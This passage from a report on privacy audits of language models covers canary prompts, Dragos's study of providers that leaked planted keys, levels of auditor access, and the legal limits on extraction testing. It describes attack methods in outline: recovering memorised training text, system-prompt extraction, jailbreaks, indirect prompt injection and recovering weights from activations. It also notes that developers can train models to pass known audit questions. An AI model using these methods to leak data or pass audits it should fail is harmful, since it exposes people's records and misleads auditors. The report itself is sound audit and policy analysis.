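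If the aim is removal, retraining without the data avoids the need for a recovery test. A model trained without her letter can't contain anything learned from it. Someone still has to check the training records and look for copies, but nobody has to extract anything from the model. However, Wang and Niu's team says retraining a large model from scratch is often prohibitively expensive, and Song and colleagues say the same of exact methods that retrain only part of a system.

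Retraining would cost the clinic much less because it fine-tuned an existing open-weight model on the letters. It can go back to the original weights and repeat only the fine-tuning, without her letter. It would also have to delete every copy of the old model, including any its supplier kept.

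## How an audit can look inside a model and expose less

After the clinic retrains its assistant without the woman's letter, it still has to check whether the new model leaks anyone else's, ideally without an auditor reading those letters. Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to reduce that exposure, from testing on invented data to withholding details when they publish. Proposals for outside audits mostly try to protect the developer's secrets from the auditor and often do much less to protect patients' privacy.

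### Invented letters

The clinic could write letters from imaginary patients, add them to the training data and later try to extract them. The auditor would see only invented text and would not need the real letters. The studies of secret-keeping models and of unlearning used the same idea.

A random planted secret also lets the tester calculate exactly how likely a lucky match is. Suppose the clinic picks a five-digit patient number at random and puts it in an invented letter. After training, the auditor ranks all N = 100,000 possible numbers by the probability the model gives each one at that point in the letter. If the model has learned nothing about the number, every rank is equally likely, so

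Pr(rank ≤ r) = r / N

The planted number would land in the top 100 by luck only once in a thousand tests. The calculation is harder for real phone numbers, because area codes make some far more likely than others. The ranking requires log-probabilities, so the auditor needs at least grey-box access.

The clinic could also plant some letters once and others ten times to learn how many copies it takes before its own model repeats one.

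The test can miss leaks that depend on something the invented letters lack, such as unnoticed copies of a real letter in the training data. Someone also has to plant the letters before training, so an outside auditor who arrives after training can't use this method, but can still plant a secret in a prompt.

### Two million traceable prompts

Dragos, an industrial security company, planted secrets in prompts to find out who reads the text that customers send to AI services. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the company sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained web links and working keys to empty accounts with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew that somebody had read that prompt and could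 look up which model and privacy setting the prompt had used.

The study measured leaks by the companies that handle prompts, and it did not test whether models leak. Nobody extracted a key from a model's weights or replies. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), Dragos's own report, describes three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and ignored "Zero Data Retention" settings, which are supposed to prevent a provider from storing a request after processing it.

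In the largest breach, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that some keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos therefore thinks the attackers copied requests as they arrived. Nobody has confirmed this, but if Dragos is right, a retention setting could not have protected those requests.

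The study also found companies and individuals reading prompts without a break-in. Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI services logged the requests that passed through their systems, and a person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. Software can open links automatically, so this alone doesn't prove that the lab kept the prompts.

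The evidence is better for one prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it had almost certainly seen a stored copy of the prompt.

OpenRouter, a request-forwarding service, announced its response on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting the test to keep checking providers.

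Planted keys reveal a theft only if the thief uses them, so there were at least three breaches. AWS keys also attract people who want cloud accounts. Someone who wanted medical records could copy a patient's letter without using the key beside it. Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly took real customers' requests too, because the providers handled them alongside the bait, but the planted secrets can't show whose.

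If the clinic's own audit ran an extraction test on a hosted model using the openings of real letters, every company on the route could read those openings. Dragos traced about two thousand routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. The audit would avoid this risk if it used invented letters or a model on the clinic's own computers.

### How much of the model an auditor needs

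An auditor who can only type questions can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. A developer who knows the questions in advance can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the clinic's assistant never repeats a letter, the auditor can't tell whether the model never memorised it or an output filter is blocking it.

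White-box access lets an auditor search for failures much more efficiently, read the model's activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out what its developer has suppressed. Access to the training data also helps. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

Later evidence supports parts of this argument better than others. Fine-tuning and log-probabilities have both exposed leaks that simpler tests missed, but tools that read activations often did no better than methods that used only text. Fine-tuning and log-probabilities therefore look more useful for a privacy audit than those tools.

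Casper and colleagues also suggest using activations to show that something is absent. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not flatter users' politics than any set of sample answers. The reasoning is sound, but the test might rarely reassure auditors, because researchers have used probes to read users' gender and age from the activations of several models. Being able to read a trait also does not prove that the model uses it.

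Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| Level | Model access | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
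| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

At AL1, an auditor of the clinic's assistant would see only its replies, and could miss letters that safeguards keep out of them. At AL2, the auditor would also see log-probabilities, which would expose many of those letters, but could still miss text that the model reveals only after fine-tuning. At AL3, the auditor would see almost everything, possibly including the letters themselves if the clinic shares its training data.

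The levels are designed for dangerous capabilities, which are a poor guide to privacy risk. The clinic's assistant might get only AL1 because it is a minor update to an existing model, even though its training data is far more sensitive than most of the original model's.

Deeper access can cause developers problems besides leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. Employees also have to supervise the work, and a long evaluation may delay a release. On leaks, Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. Developers may also fear that an audit would reveal poor performance or careless risk management, they add. While lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021,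 Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

This dispute is about the developer's interests and the public's safety, and it leaves out the patient. Whenever an auditor extracts her letter, one more person reads it, even if that person has signed a confidentiality agreement.

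For now, developers decide how much outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some don't name their outside assessors, and that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without identifying the people or organisations involved. Charnock and colleagues cite two recent improvements, longer evaluations and access to models' written reasoning, but neither amounts to white-box access. Anthropic itself ran the pre-release audits that examined Claude's activations.

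### Working under the developer's control

Developers could let auditors run white-box tests without handing over the weights. Casper et al. and Charnock et al. discuss several ways to do this, each of which limits the audit differently.

| Setting | What the auditor sees | What stays hidden | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure room at the developer's premises | Weights, activations and any text the tests recover | Outsiders see only what the auditor may report | Problems that take longer to find than the visit allows |
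| Remote queries on the model's internals | Results returned by the service | The auditor can't copy the weights | Anything that needs a test the service doesn't support |
| A mock model and mock data | The mock versions, then results from the real ones | The auditor can't see the real weights or training text | Problems that the mock versions gave no reason to look for |
| Protected hardware | The result of an agreed computation | The auditor can't see the weights or data | Anything outside the agreed computation |

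Secure rooms have the clearest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities on site. An AI auditor in a secure room could work flexibly, with little chance to copy the model. But Casper and colleagues doubt that companies could enforce confidentiality rules on visitors as firmly as on employees without legal support.

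Charnock and colleagues list further safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an auditor opens, and access only to what each person's role requires. A privacy audit could also restrict access by role, with one person running the extraction test and telling the rest of the team only how many letters were recovered. That person would still see the patients' letters, unless software compared the output with the originals and then deleted it.

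Remote queries already exist in a limited form. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers change a model without receiving its weights, and Casper and colleagues cite the GPT-3.5 version as an example of this kind of access. Nasr's team later used the service to recover training text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers.

Remote access can also expose the weights themselves. One layer's basic operation is to multiply a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W, which gives y = Wx. If a service returns both lists, an auditor can collect them for as many suitably different inputs as x has numbers. Putting the x lists side by side in a matrix X, and the y lists in a matrix Y, the auditor can solve

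W = YX⁻¹

Rounding and extra steps inside the layer make this harder in practice, but it shows why a ban on sharing weights isn't enough. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights may be safer than sharing some combinations of weights and activations. They propose letting developers object to particular requests, with someone else settling the dispute. They consider it an open research problem to design a service that is both secure and flexible enough for rigorous audits.

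A mock model would suit the clinic well because it protects the patients from the auditor and also protects the clinic. The auditor could write an extraction test using a model trained on invented letters, then send the test to the clinic to run on the real model. Someone would have to check that the test returned only counts, since a carelessly or dishonestly written test could also return the real letters.

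An auditor who sees only the results of a prepared test has to decide in advance what to measure. Anthropic's team traced Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data by following up an idea they got from reading explanations. They could not have done this with only the results of a prepared test.

Protected hardware, such as a secure enclave, is less developed. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run a program on confidential data without showing the data to the program's author. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it, though proving that a test ran correctly does not show that it was a good test. Charnock and colleagues think such tools could allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information, but say they probably need to handle large computations more efficiently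 and be easier to operate before auditors can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

### Reporting a rate

An audit report can expose patients even if the auditor handled their letters carefully. The simplest protection is to publish how many letters the test recovered and leave out their contents. But readers then can't judge how serious the leaks were, because a recovered greeting counts the same as a recovered diagnosis. The auditor could sort the results into broad categories, such as contact details and medical facts, but small categories make individuals easier to identify.

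Even a plain total can give someone away. Suppose the clinic reports that 12 of 400 patients' letters came out, then removes one patient and finds 11 of 399 with an otherwise identical test. Anyone who knows who left can work out that hers was among the 12. Differential privacy can protect published counts as well as trained models. If each patient adds at most one to the count, the auditor can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a standard choice, with standard deviation

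σ = √2 / ε

With ε = 1, the published number is typically off by about 1.4. That error hardly matters for a total of 200, but it makes a total of one or two meaningless.

A rate also means little unless readers know how it was measured. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had and what techniques they used. For an extraction test, that includes the number of attempts, which auditors can report without publishing the wording of an attack.

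### What researchers hold back

Dragos told the three breached providers what it had found before publishing its report, which does not name them. Delay and anonymity give a company time to fix a fault before more attackers learn about it. For example, OpenAI restricted its log-probability feature after researchers disclosed an attack that used it. This works for hosted services, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, though it can use the delay to prepare a better version.

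Customers also may not know whether their provider was affected, because some providers have not been named. As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and KBY Technologies notes that nobody has said whether they are the three that Dragos found. OpenRouter has notified its own potentially affected customers and links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but says that some affected providers have published nothing. A business that buys directly from one of those providers may not know that anyone read its prompts, and the people whose details were in the prompts are even less likely to find out.

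Holding back part of a secret can also strengthen the evidence. Dragos could tell that the link in the Feishu chat came from a stored prompt only because it had disclosed no more than eight characters. The clinic's auditor could publish an outline of the planted letters but keep the full text private, so any later copy of that text would suggest a leak.

### Releasing the tools to everyone

Anthropic took a more open approach with its natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for popular open models, along with the training code. They also released a public website, built with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, where people can try the autoencoders. The website's operator could in principle refuse a user, but nobody controls who uses the downloaded copies.

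The best argument for the release is that other researchers have already used it to find faults. Lek's team, for instance, used the published autoencoders to measure how often the explanations they produce contain unsupported claims. Without the release, outsiders would have had to trust Anthropic's account of the errors or use a great deal of computing power to train their own autoencoders. Casper and colleagues had warned that researchers outside the industry would struggle to improve audit methods without enough access and resources.

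Keeping the method secret might not have kept it from others for long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related approach at about the same time. Using the autoencoders also requires access to a model's activations, and anyone with that access to an open model can already use simpler tools such as probes, or fine-tune the model.

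The argument against release is that it makes intrusive uses easier. A company that runs an open-weight chatbot could use a ready-made autoencoder to write down guesses about its users' gender or occupation, without collecting labelled examples and training a probe for each trait. The users would not know, and some of the guesses would be wrong. The published autoencoders may also work on models fine-tuned on private data, as verbalizers did on model copies trained to hide a word. If these uses become common, Anthropic can't withdraw the autoencoders that people have already downloaded.

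On present evidence, the benefits of releasing this tool probably outweigh the added risk, because it is better at revealing themes than exact details and has not been shown to recover private training records. The balance would be different for a tool built to release personal data, such as the steering directions that made a model output more real phone numbers. Auditors with a legitimate need could get such a direction on request, and few other people have a good reason to want one.

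The release covers open models but not Claude, so outsiders can study how often the method goes wrong in general, but they can't check the explanations that Anthropic's audits of Claude relied on.

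## Who may run these tools: contracts, law and courts

Outsiders who want to test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini usually have to open an account and accept the company's terms, which restrict many of the tests that researchers have used to find memorised text and hidden prompts. Privacy, copyright and trade-secret law also apply. These laws sometimes give a reason to run a test that the terms forbid, because it may produce the evidence that a regulator or a court needs.

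### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to carry out "unsolicited safety testing" or circumvent the company's safeguards. Customers may use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, within limits meant mainly to stop them from training rival models. OpenAI does not explain how to distinguish research from safety testing. A historian who asks ChatGPT to continue passages from an archive, to see whether it memorised them, could be doing either.

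OpenAI also bans attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by bypassing safeguards. The ban appears among the rules on training rival models, but its wording would also cover an auditor who only wants to compare a model's reasoning with its answer.

Whether a test is allowed also depends on how the tester sends questions. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to individual customers, prohibit extracting data or output automatically. Finding a rare leak may take thousands of attempts, more than most people would type by hand. At least one version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* allows customers to extract data only as permitted through its APIs. Automated testing is therefore more likely to be allowed through an API account, though the usage policies still apply.

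Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users may not bypass its guardrails without prior authorisation, for instance by jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). They also may not seek access to health data or to confidential or proprietary information without permission. The policy has an exception for authorised security research, but it appears in the rules on attacking computer systems, and Anthropic does not repeat it beside the ban on jailbreaking. So a researcher can't safely assume that the exception covers an attempt to recover training text.

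The US version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since July 30, allows jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting" only within Google's own testing programmes. Google's most explicit rule on extraction, in an April 2025 copy of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, bars developers from attempting to extract any component of the service, "including the underlying data or models". Read literally, this could cover a tester who only asks the model to finish a sentence from its training data. Under its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google may make exceptions on scientific or educational grounds, but researchers have no right to one.

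All three companies accept that the law may override their bans on reverse engineering. In the European Union, the Software Directive lets a lawful user of a computer program observe and test how it works, and a contract can't remove that right. But lawmakers had in mind programs that people run from their own copy, so it is unclear how far the right helps someone who sends questions to a model on a company's computers.

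For most people who break these rules, the likely penalty is a closed account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account as well as on its AI products. Users can appeal. Google's terms also require organisations to cover its expenses if their breach leads someone else to sue it. If a university's test exposed a patient's details and the patient sued Google, the company could try to recover its costs from the university. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individual users of Claude accept a similar duty, which extends to alleged breaches.

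*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek published in November 2025. The researchers concluded that the terms prohibit research on breaking guardrails, despite its importance. They also had trouble finding out which of Google's several policies applied to Gemini. OpenAI required its own review of any use for national security, but the researchers found no direct way to request one. This could affect a privacy study with military funding even if the study was unrelated to defence.

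Some of the restrictions protect people from the tools described earlier. OpenAI bans the use of its services to profile individuals or infer their sensitive attributes, and Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions. Davidson and colleagues point out that the same rules can stop social scientists from studying such inferences. A study of invented users harms nobody's privacy, but a researcher still has to guess whether the company would agree.

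The model's licence, rather than these service terms, governs an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer, and licences vary. The developer also has no practical way to monitor downloaded copies, so contractual control is often weakest over the people who have the most access to a model.

### What companies pay people to report

Companies also invite some testing through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. The programme accepts reports of attacks in which text planted by a third party makes a user's AI agent leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of model outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information about reasoning. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for particular dangers.

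The programme thus pays for a kind of disclosure that the usage policies otherwise forbid people to seek by circumventing safeguards. It does not list the recovery of memorised training text among the flaws it covers. A researcher who found a stranger's phone number could still report it, because OpenAI considers other flaws that lead directly to user harm case by case. But the stranger may never have used ChatGPT, and so may not count as a user.

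Under a policy dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model responses from its public bug bounty and gives a separate email address for reporting them. The bounty's research rules would be a poor fit for extraction tests. Testers may not access data on purpose or keep any, and they may not disclose a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. Someone testing for memorised text accesses data on purpose and usually needs to keep a record to prove that the text matches a source.

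Google has been more willing to pay for reports of leaks, provided the leaks contain something sensitive. In 2023 it accepted reports of system-prompt extraction only if the prompt held sensitive information, and its list of attacks included one that reconstructs sensitive training examples word for word (Google, 2023). According to SecurityWeek, a newer Google programme offers up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from its main products. This is a sensible way to rank leaks by the harm they could do, but it leaves out researchers who want to study a harmless prompt because it shows how an assistant treats its users.

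### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Critics of this system argue that a company should not decide alone who may look for faults in its products. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith.

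*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) sets out what such a promise would need. It proposes a legal safe harbour to protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow established rules for disclosing security flaws, and a technical one to stop companies from closing researchers' accounts. The most important condition is that companies must not have sole discretion over whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic had a clause giving it that discretion when the proposal was published, and it has one now. Under its 2026 bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action if, in its "sole determination", the researcher made a good-faith effort.

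Companies have a reason to keep some discretion. An attacker who stole customers' data could also call the theft research, and a company can hardly promise in advance to accept that. But an independent referee could judge what counts as research with less stake in the result. Davidson and colleagues suggest a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, which would allow genuine research under ethical oversight. University ethics committees already review many studies of people, so they could perhaps provide some of that oversight.

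In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, offered those companies a shared AI safe harbour (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against the researchers, exempt them from some of its restrictive terms, and support them if somebody else makes a legal claim. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls.

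A platform that adopted the safe harbour could promise not to sue over its own systems, but it could not make that promise for the businesses that had built applications on them. This limit matters for hidden prompts, which belonged to many different developers in the 1,200 applications that Yang and colleagues tested. The platform also could not waive the rights of a patient whose letter came out of the model.

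Criminal law adds more uncertainty. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's article *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A test of whether a chatbot repeats private letters may reveal no security flaw in the usual sense, because the software is working as designed.

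Researchers also asked for an exemption from Section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The Office was sympathetic to the research but found too little evidence that Section 1201 was hindering it. Companies' control of accounts and their terms of service seemed to be the larger obstacle. The decision left AI researchers without the clear protection they wanted, though it did not make every jailbreak illegal. An older exemption for security research remains, and the next full set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

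The United Kingdom has a narrower protection that does not depend on a company's goodwill. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can be a crime to re-identify people in de-identified data without permission. Someone testing how well the data was de-identified has a defence if they reasonably believed the test was in the public interest, intended no harm, and promptly told the regulator or the organisation responsible. It is unclear whether the offence or the defence would apply to a name recovered from a model. Still, the Act shows that a legislature can define good faith in terms a court can check.

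### When a model counts as personal data

In the European Union, privacy law gives developers a reason to run the extraction tests that their terms discourage outsiders from running. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. If a finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not govern the model itself. If it isn't, the developer needs a legal basis for keeping and using the model, and people may be able to ask for their data to be erased from it.

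In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data it was trained on: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that a query could return the data, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

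The Board gives no number for "insignificant", but it focuses on the risk to each person, so a low average risk is a poor defence. A developer would have to look for the most exposed patients, as Knolle's team recommended for medical models.

The opinion lists evidence that could support a claim of anonymity, including careful selection of the training data, methods that limit memorisation, and tests against known attacks such as membership inference and the reproduction of training data. A model that only a company's employees can query may need different tests from one whose weights anyone can download. If the developer's records do not show that it took effective steps to anonymise the model, a regulator may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

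Even so, not every outsider is allowed to run the same tests. A tester who recovers a real person's phone number is handling personal data, and generally needs a legal basis for collecting and storing it. The rules for health data are stricter. A hospital that rents a commercial model needs to know whether the model leaks, but the supplier's terms may stop it from testing this, so it may have to rely on the supplier's own results.

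The French regulator, the CNIL, is trying to standardise tests of whether AI models reveal personal data. In June 2025, it announced PANAME, a project with the national cybersecurity agency, a government centre of digital expertise and a French research programme on privacy. The partners planned to spend 18 months building a software library for these tests, and to make at least part of it open source. The CNIL said that many existing tests come from academic papers and are hard for companies to use. A common library would let regulators compare results, but other people could use a public version to look for leaks.

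The CNIL also recommends a procedure for companies to follow when someone asks about their data in a generative model. The company queries its own model, using details that the person supplies, to see what the model may have memorised about them. A patient can then benefit from an extraction test without running one. But she has to give the company more information about herself, and an unsuccessful search may only mean that the company asked the wrong questions.

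Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure but doesn't specify how a company should delete something from a model. The CNIL's guidance favours retraining when that is proportionate, and accepts other measures, such as output filters, when it isn't. This is a practical compromise for a company whose model took months to train, but a patient who asks for her letter to be removed may find that it is only blocked from the model's output. The clinic would find it harder to argue that retraining costs too much, since it only has to repeat its fine-tuning.

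Some regulators and lawyers dispute that language models store personal data at all. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that they do not, because training breaks text into tokens and turns it into general mathematical relationships. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

*LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026) makes a similar argument for the United States. Stout writes that models keep no retrievable records, that most apparent personal data in their replies is guesswork or comes from elsewhere, and that liability should depend mainly on disclosure and use. He worries that stricter rules would hold back useful technology because of rare or misunderstood harms. He is right that a false statement about somebody does not show that the model memorised anything. A chatbot with web search may also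 have just found a true statement online.

Stout's evidence that memorisation is rare is less convincing as a guide to one person's risk. He cites the early study of GPT-2 as finding 604 cases of memorisation in more than 600,000 outputs, a rate of about 0.1%. But the researchers checked only 1,800 selected outputs, so the study can't show that the rest contained nothing memorised. Stout also reasons that details which appear only once online are unlikely to appear in a model's output. That may reassure most private individuals about pre-training data, but it offers little reassurance to patients whose letters a clinic uses for fine-tuning, which may go over each letter several times.

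The two sides disagree mainly about what should follow from the tests. Stout would treat a successful extraction as evidence of a possible disclosure, while the European Board would see a significant chance of extraction as reason to regulate the model before anyone's data gets out. There is a good case for acting early when the data includes someone's diagnosis, because it can't be made secret again once it leaks.

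### Extraction as evidence in copyright cases

Copyright cases have raised the same question about what a model contains. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, in a case about nine well-known German songs. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and ChatGPT reproduced them in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and don't store particular texts, and that users were responsible for what they asked for.

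The court disagreed on both points. It held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model, even though the model stores them only as numerical weights, and that the replies were further copies for which OpenAI was responsible. It also held that an exception for analysing text did not cover this kind of memorisation. The judges inferred that the model had stored the lyrics because the lyrics in its replies were too long and complex to have appeared by chance. Researchers use the same reasoning for extraction, although the court did not need a statistical comparison with songs that the model had never seen.

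The judgment was not final when issued, and a higher court could disagree. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator. It held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not store the pictures used to train it. The cases involved different laws, models and evidence, so both rulings could be correct, and a developer can't assume that either applies everywhere.

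*The New York Times v OpenAI* has tested whether a claimant may gather such evidence by querying the model. The newspaper's complaint, filed in December 2023, came with 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, made tens of thousands of attempts, and used deceptive prompts that violated its terms. The newspaper answered that it had simply supplied the openings of its own articles and looked for copying.

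Both sides could be describing the same tests, but they disagree about what the results prove. The number of attempts hardly matters when deciding whether GPT-4 had memorised an article, because a model is very unlikely to match hundreds of words in a row by chance. It matters a great deal when deciding whether ordinary readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper, because a passage that appears once in 10,000 attempts has probably cost the newspaper few subscriptions. Claimants would help courts by reporting how many attempts they made, including those that failed.

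The passages would be real even if obtaining them breached OpenAI's terms. But if companies could successfully sue over such breaches, authors would have to choose between following the terms and finding out whether a model had copied their work. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let most of the newspaper's case proceed without deciding whether its method of obtaining the passages was legitimate. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026) described the combined suits by authors and news publishers as still pending.

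Once a lawsuit is under way, claimants may get access that researchers lack. The newspaper's experts searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In a related case brought by authors in California, the parties agreed that the data would be kept on a secured computer without internet access at OpenAI's office. Visitors had to sign confidentiality agreements and could not bring recording devices. These rules protect the company's data much as the secure rooms proposed for safety audits would.

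They also depend on the company's cooperation. In November 2024, the publishers' lawyers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the two machines, after the lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search. Part of the work had to be redone. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional, and OpenAI disputed their account.

The publishers asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to find out how often the chatbot reproduced articles in real use, which the newspaper's own queries can't show. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. This exposes messages from people who are not part of the lawsuit to lawyers and experts,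 and removing a name does not always hide who wrote a message.

### System prompts as trade secrets

A rival's queries are easier to condemn than an author's, but it is unclear whether they break the law. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court for trade secret theft, among other claims. It alleged that a Pathway founder had used someone else's health professional identification number to get into the service, then wrote requests designed to make it reveal its system prompt.

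US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The person who took it must also have used improper means, such as lying about who they were or breaching a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering is not improper by itself. The allegation about the identification number therefore strengthened OpenEvidence's case. Without it, Pathway could have argued that it had only asked a public service questions and recorded the answers.

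Doximity, an American network for doctors, bought Pathway later in 2025. There is no known ruling in the case on whether a system prompt can remain a trade secret when the model will repeat it on request. Another court might well ask what counts as reasonable steps to keep a prompt secret, given that 89% of the applications in Yang and colleagues' study leaked theirs. Telling the model not to reveal its instructions would be some evidence that a company tried to keep them secret, though security experts no longer consider this much of a barrier.

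European law gives outsiders more freedom to study these products. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets people observe or test a publicly available product unless they have a valid duty not to, which a company's terms might create. The directive also protects some disclosures made in the public interest to reveal wrongdoing. A journalist who found that a bank's assistant secretly steered customers towards costly loans would have a stronger defence than a rival who copied the assistant's instructions to build the same product.

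### Official testers

Governments have begun to create a separate route for testers they trust. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models should have qualified independent evaluators assess those models before release, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days as adequate time for most tests. Evaluators have often had only a few days.

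The same chapter contains something close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for. After releasing a model, developers should give suitable outside evaluators free access to it, including a version with few safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately misuse confidential user data. If they come across such data, they should collect only what they need, not pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.

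That suits extraction tests better than a rule against keeping any data, but the developer still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. The code also mainly covers large-scale dangers. The four that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An evaluator might therefore have weeks to study whether a model can help with a cyberattack but no mandate to check whether it repeats medical records.

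Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them through an API or other means, which may include source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the models on its behalf. It gained its main enforcement powers over these models in August 2026.

The United States has relied on agreements between companies and the government. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that it is licensing in practice, because in June the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

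In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). The public therefore can't tell whether officials check models for memorised personal data, what they may keep, or who else sees it. Official status gives a tester permission but doesn't by itself protect the people whose data the tests might reveal.

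### Allowed, forbidden or uncertain

The same extraction test can be a legal duty for one person and a breach of contract for another.

| Who runs the test | What they may do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Test its own model, which EU privacy law may in effect require | How low the chance of a leak must be |
| An evaluator the developer invites | Run the agreed tests | Whether the agreement covers privacy, and what the evaluator may publish |
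| A bug-bounty participant | Look for the faults on the company's list | Whether a test for memorised text has legal protection |
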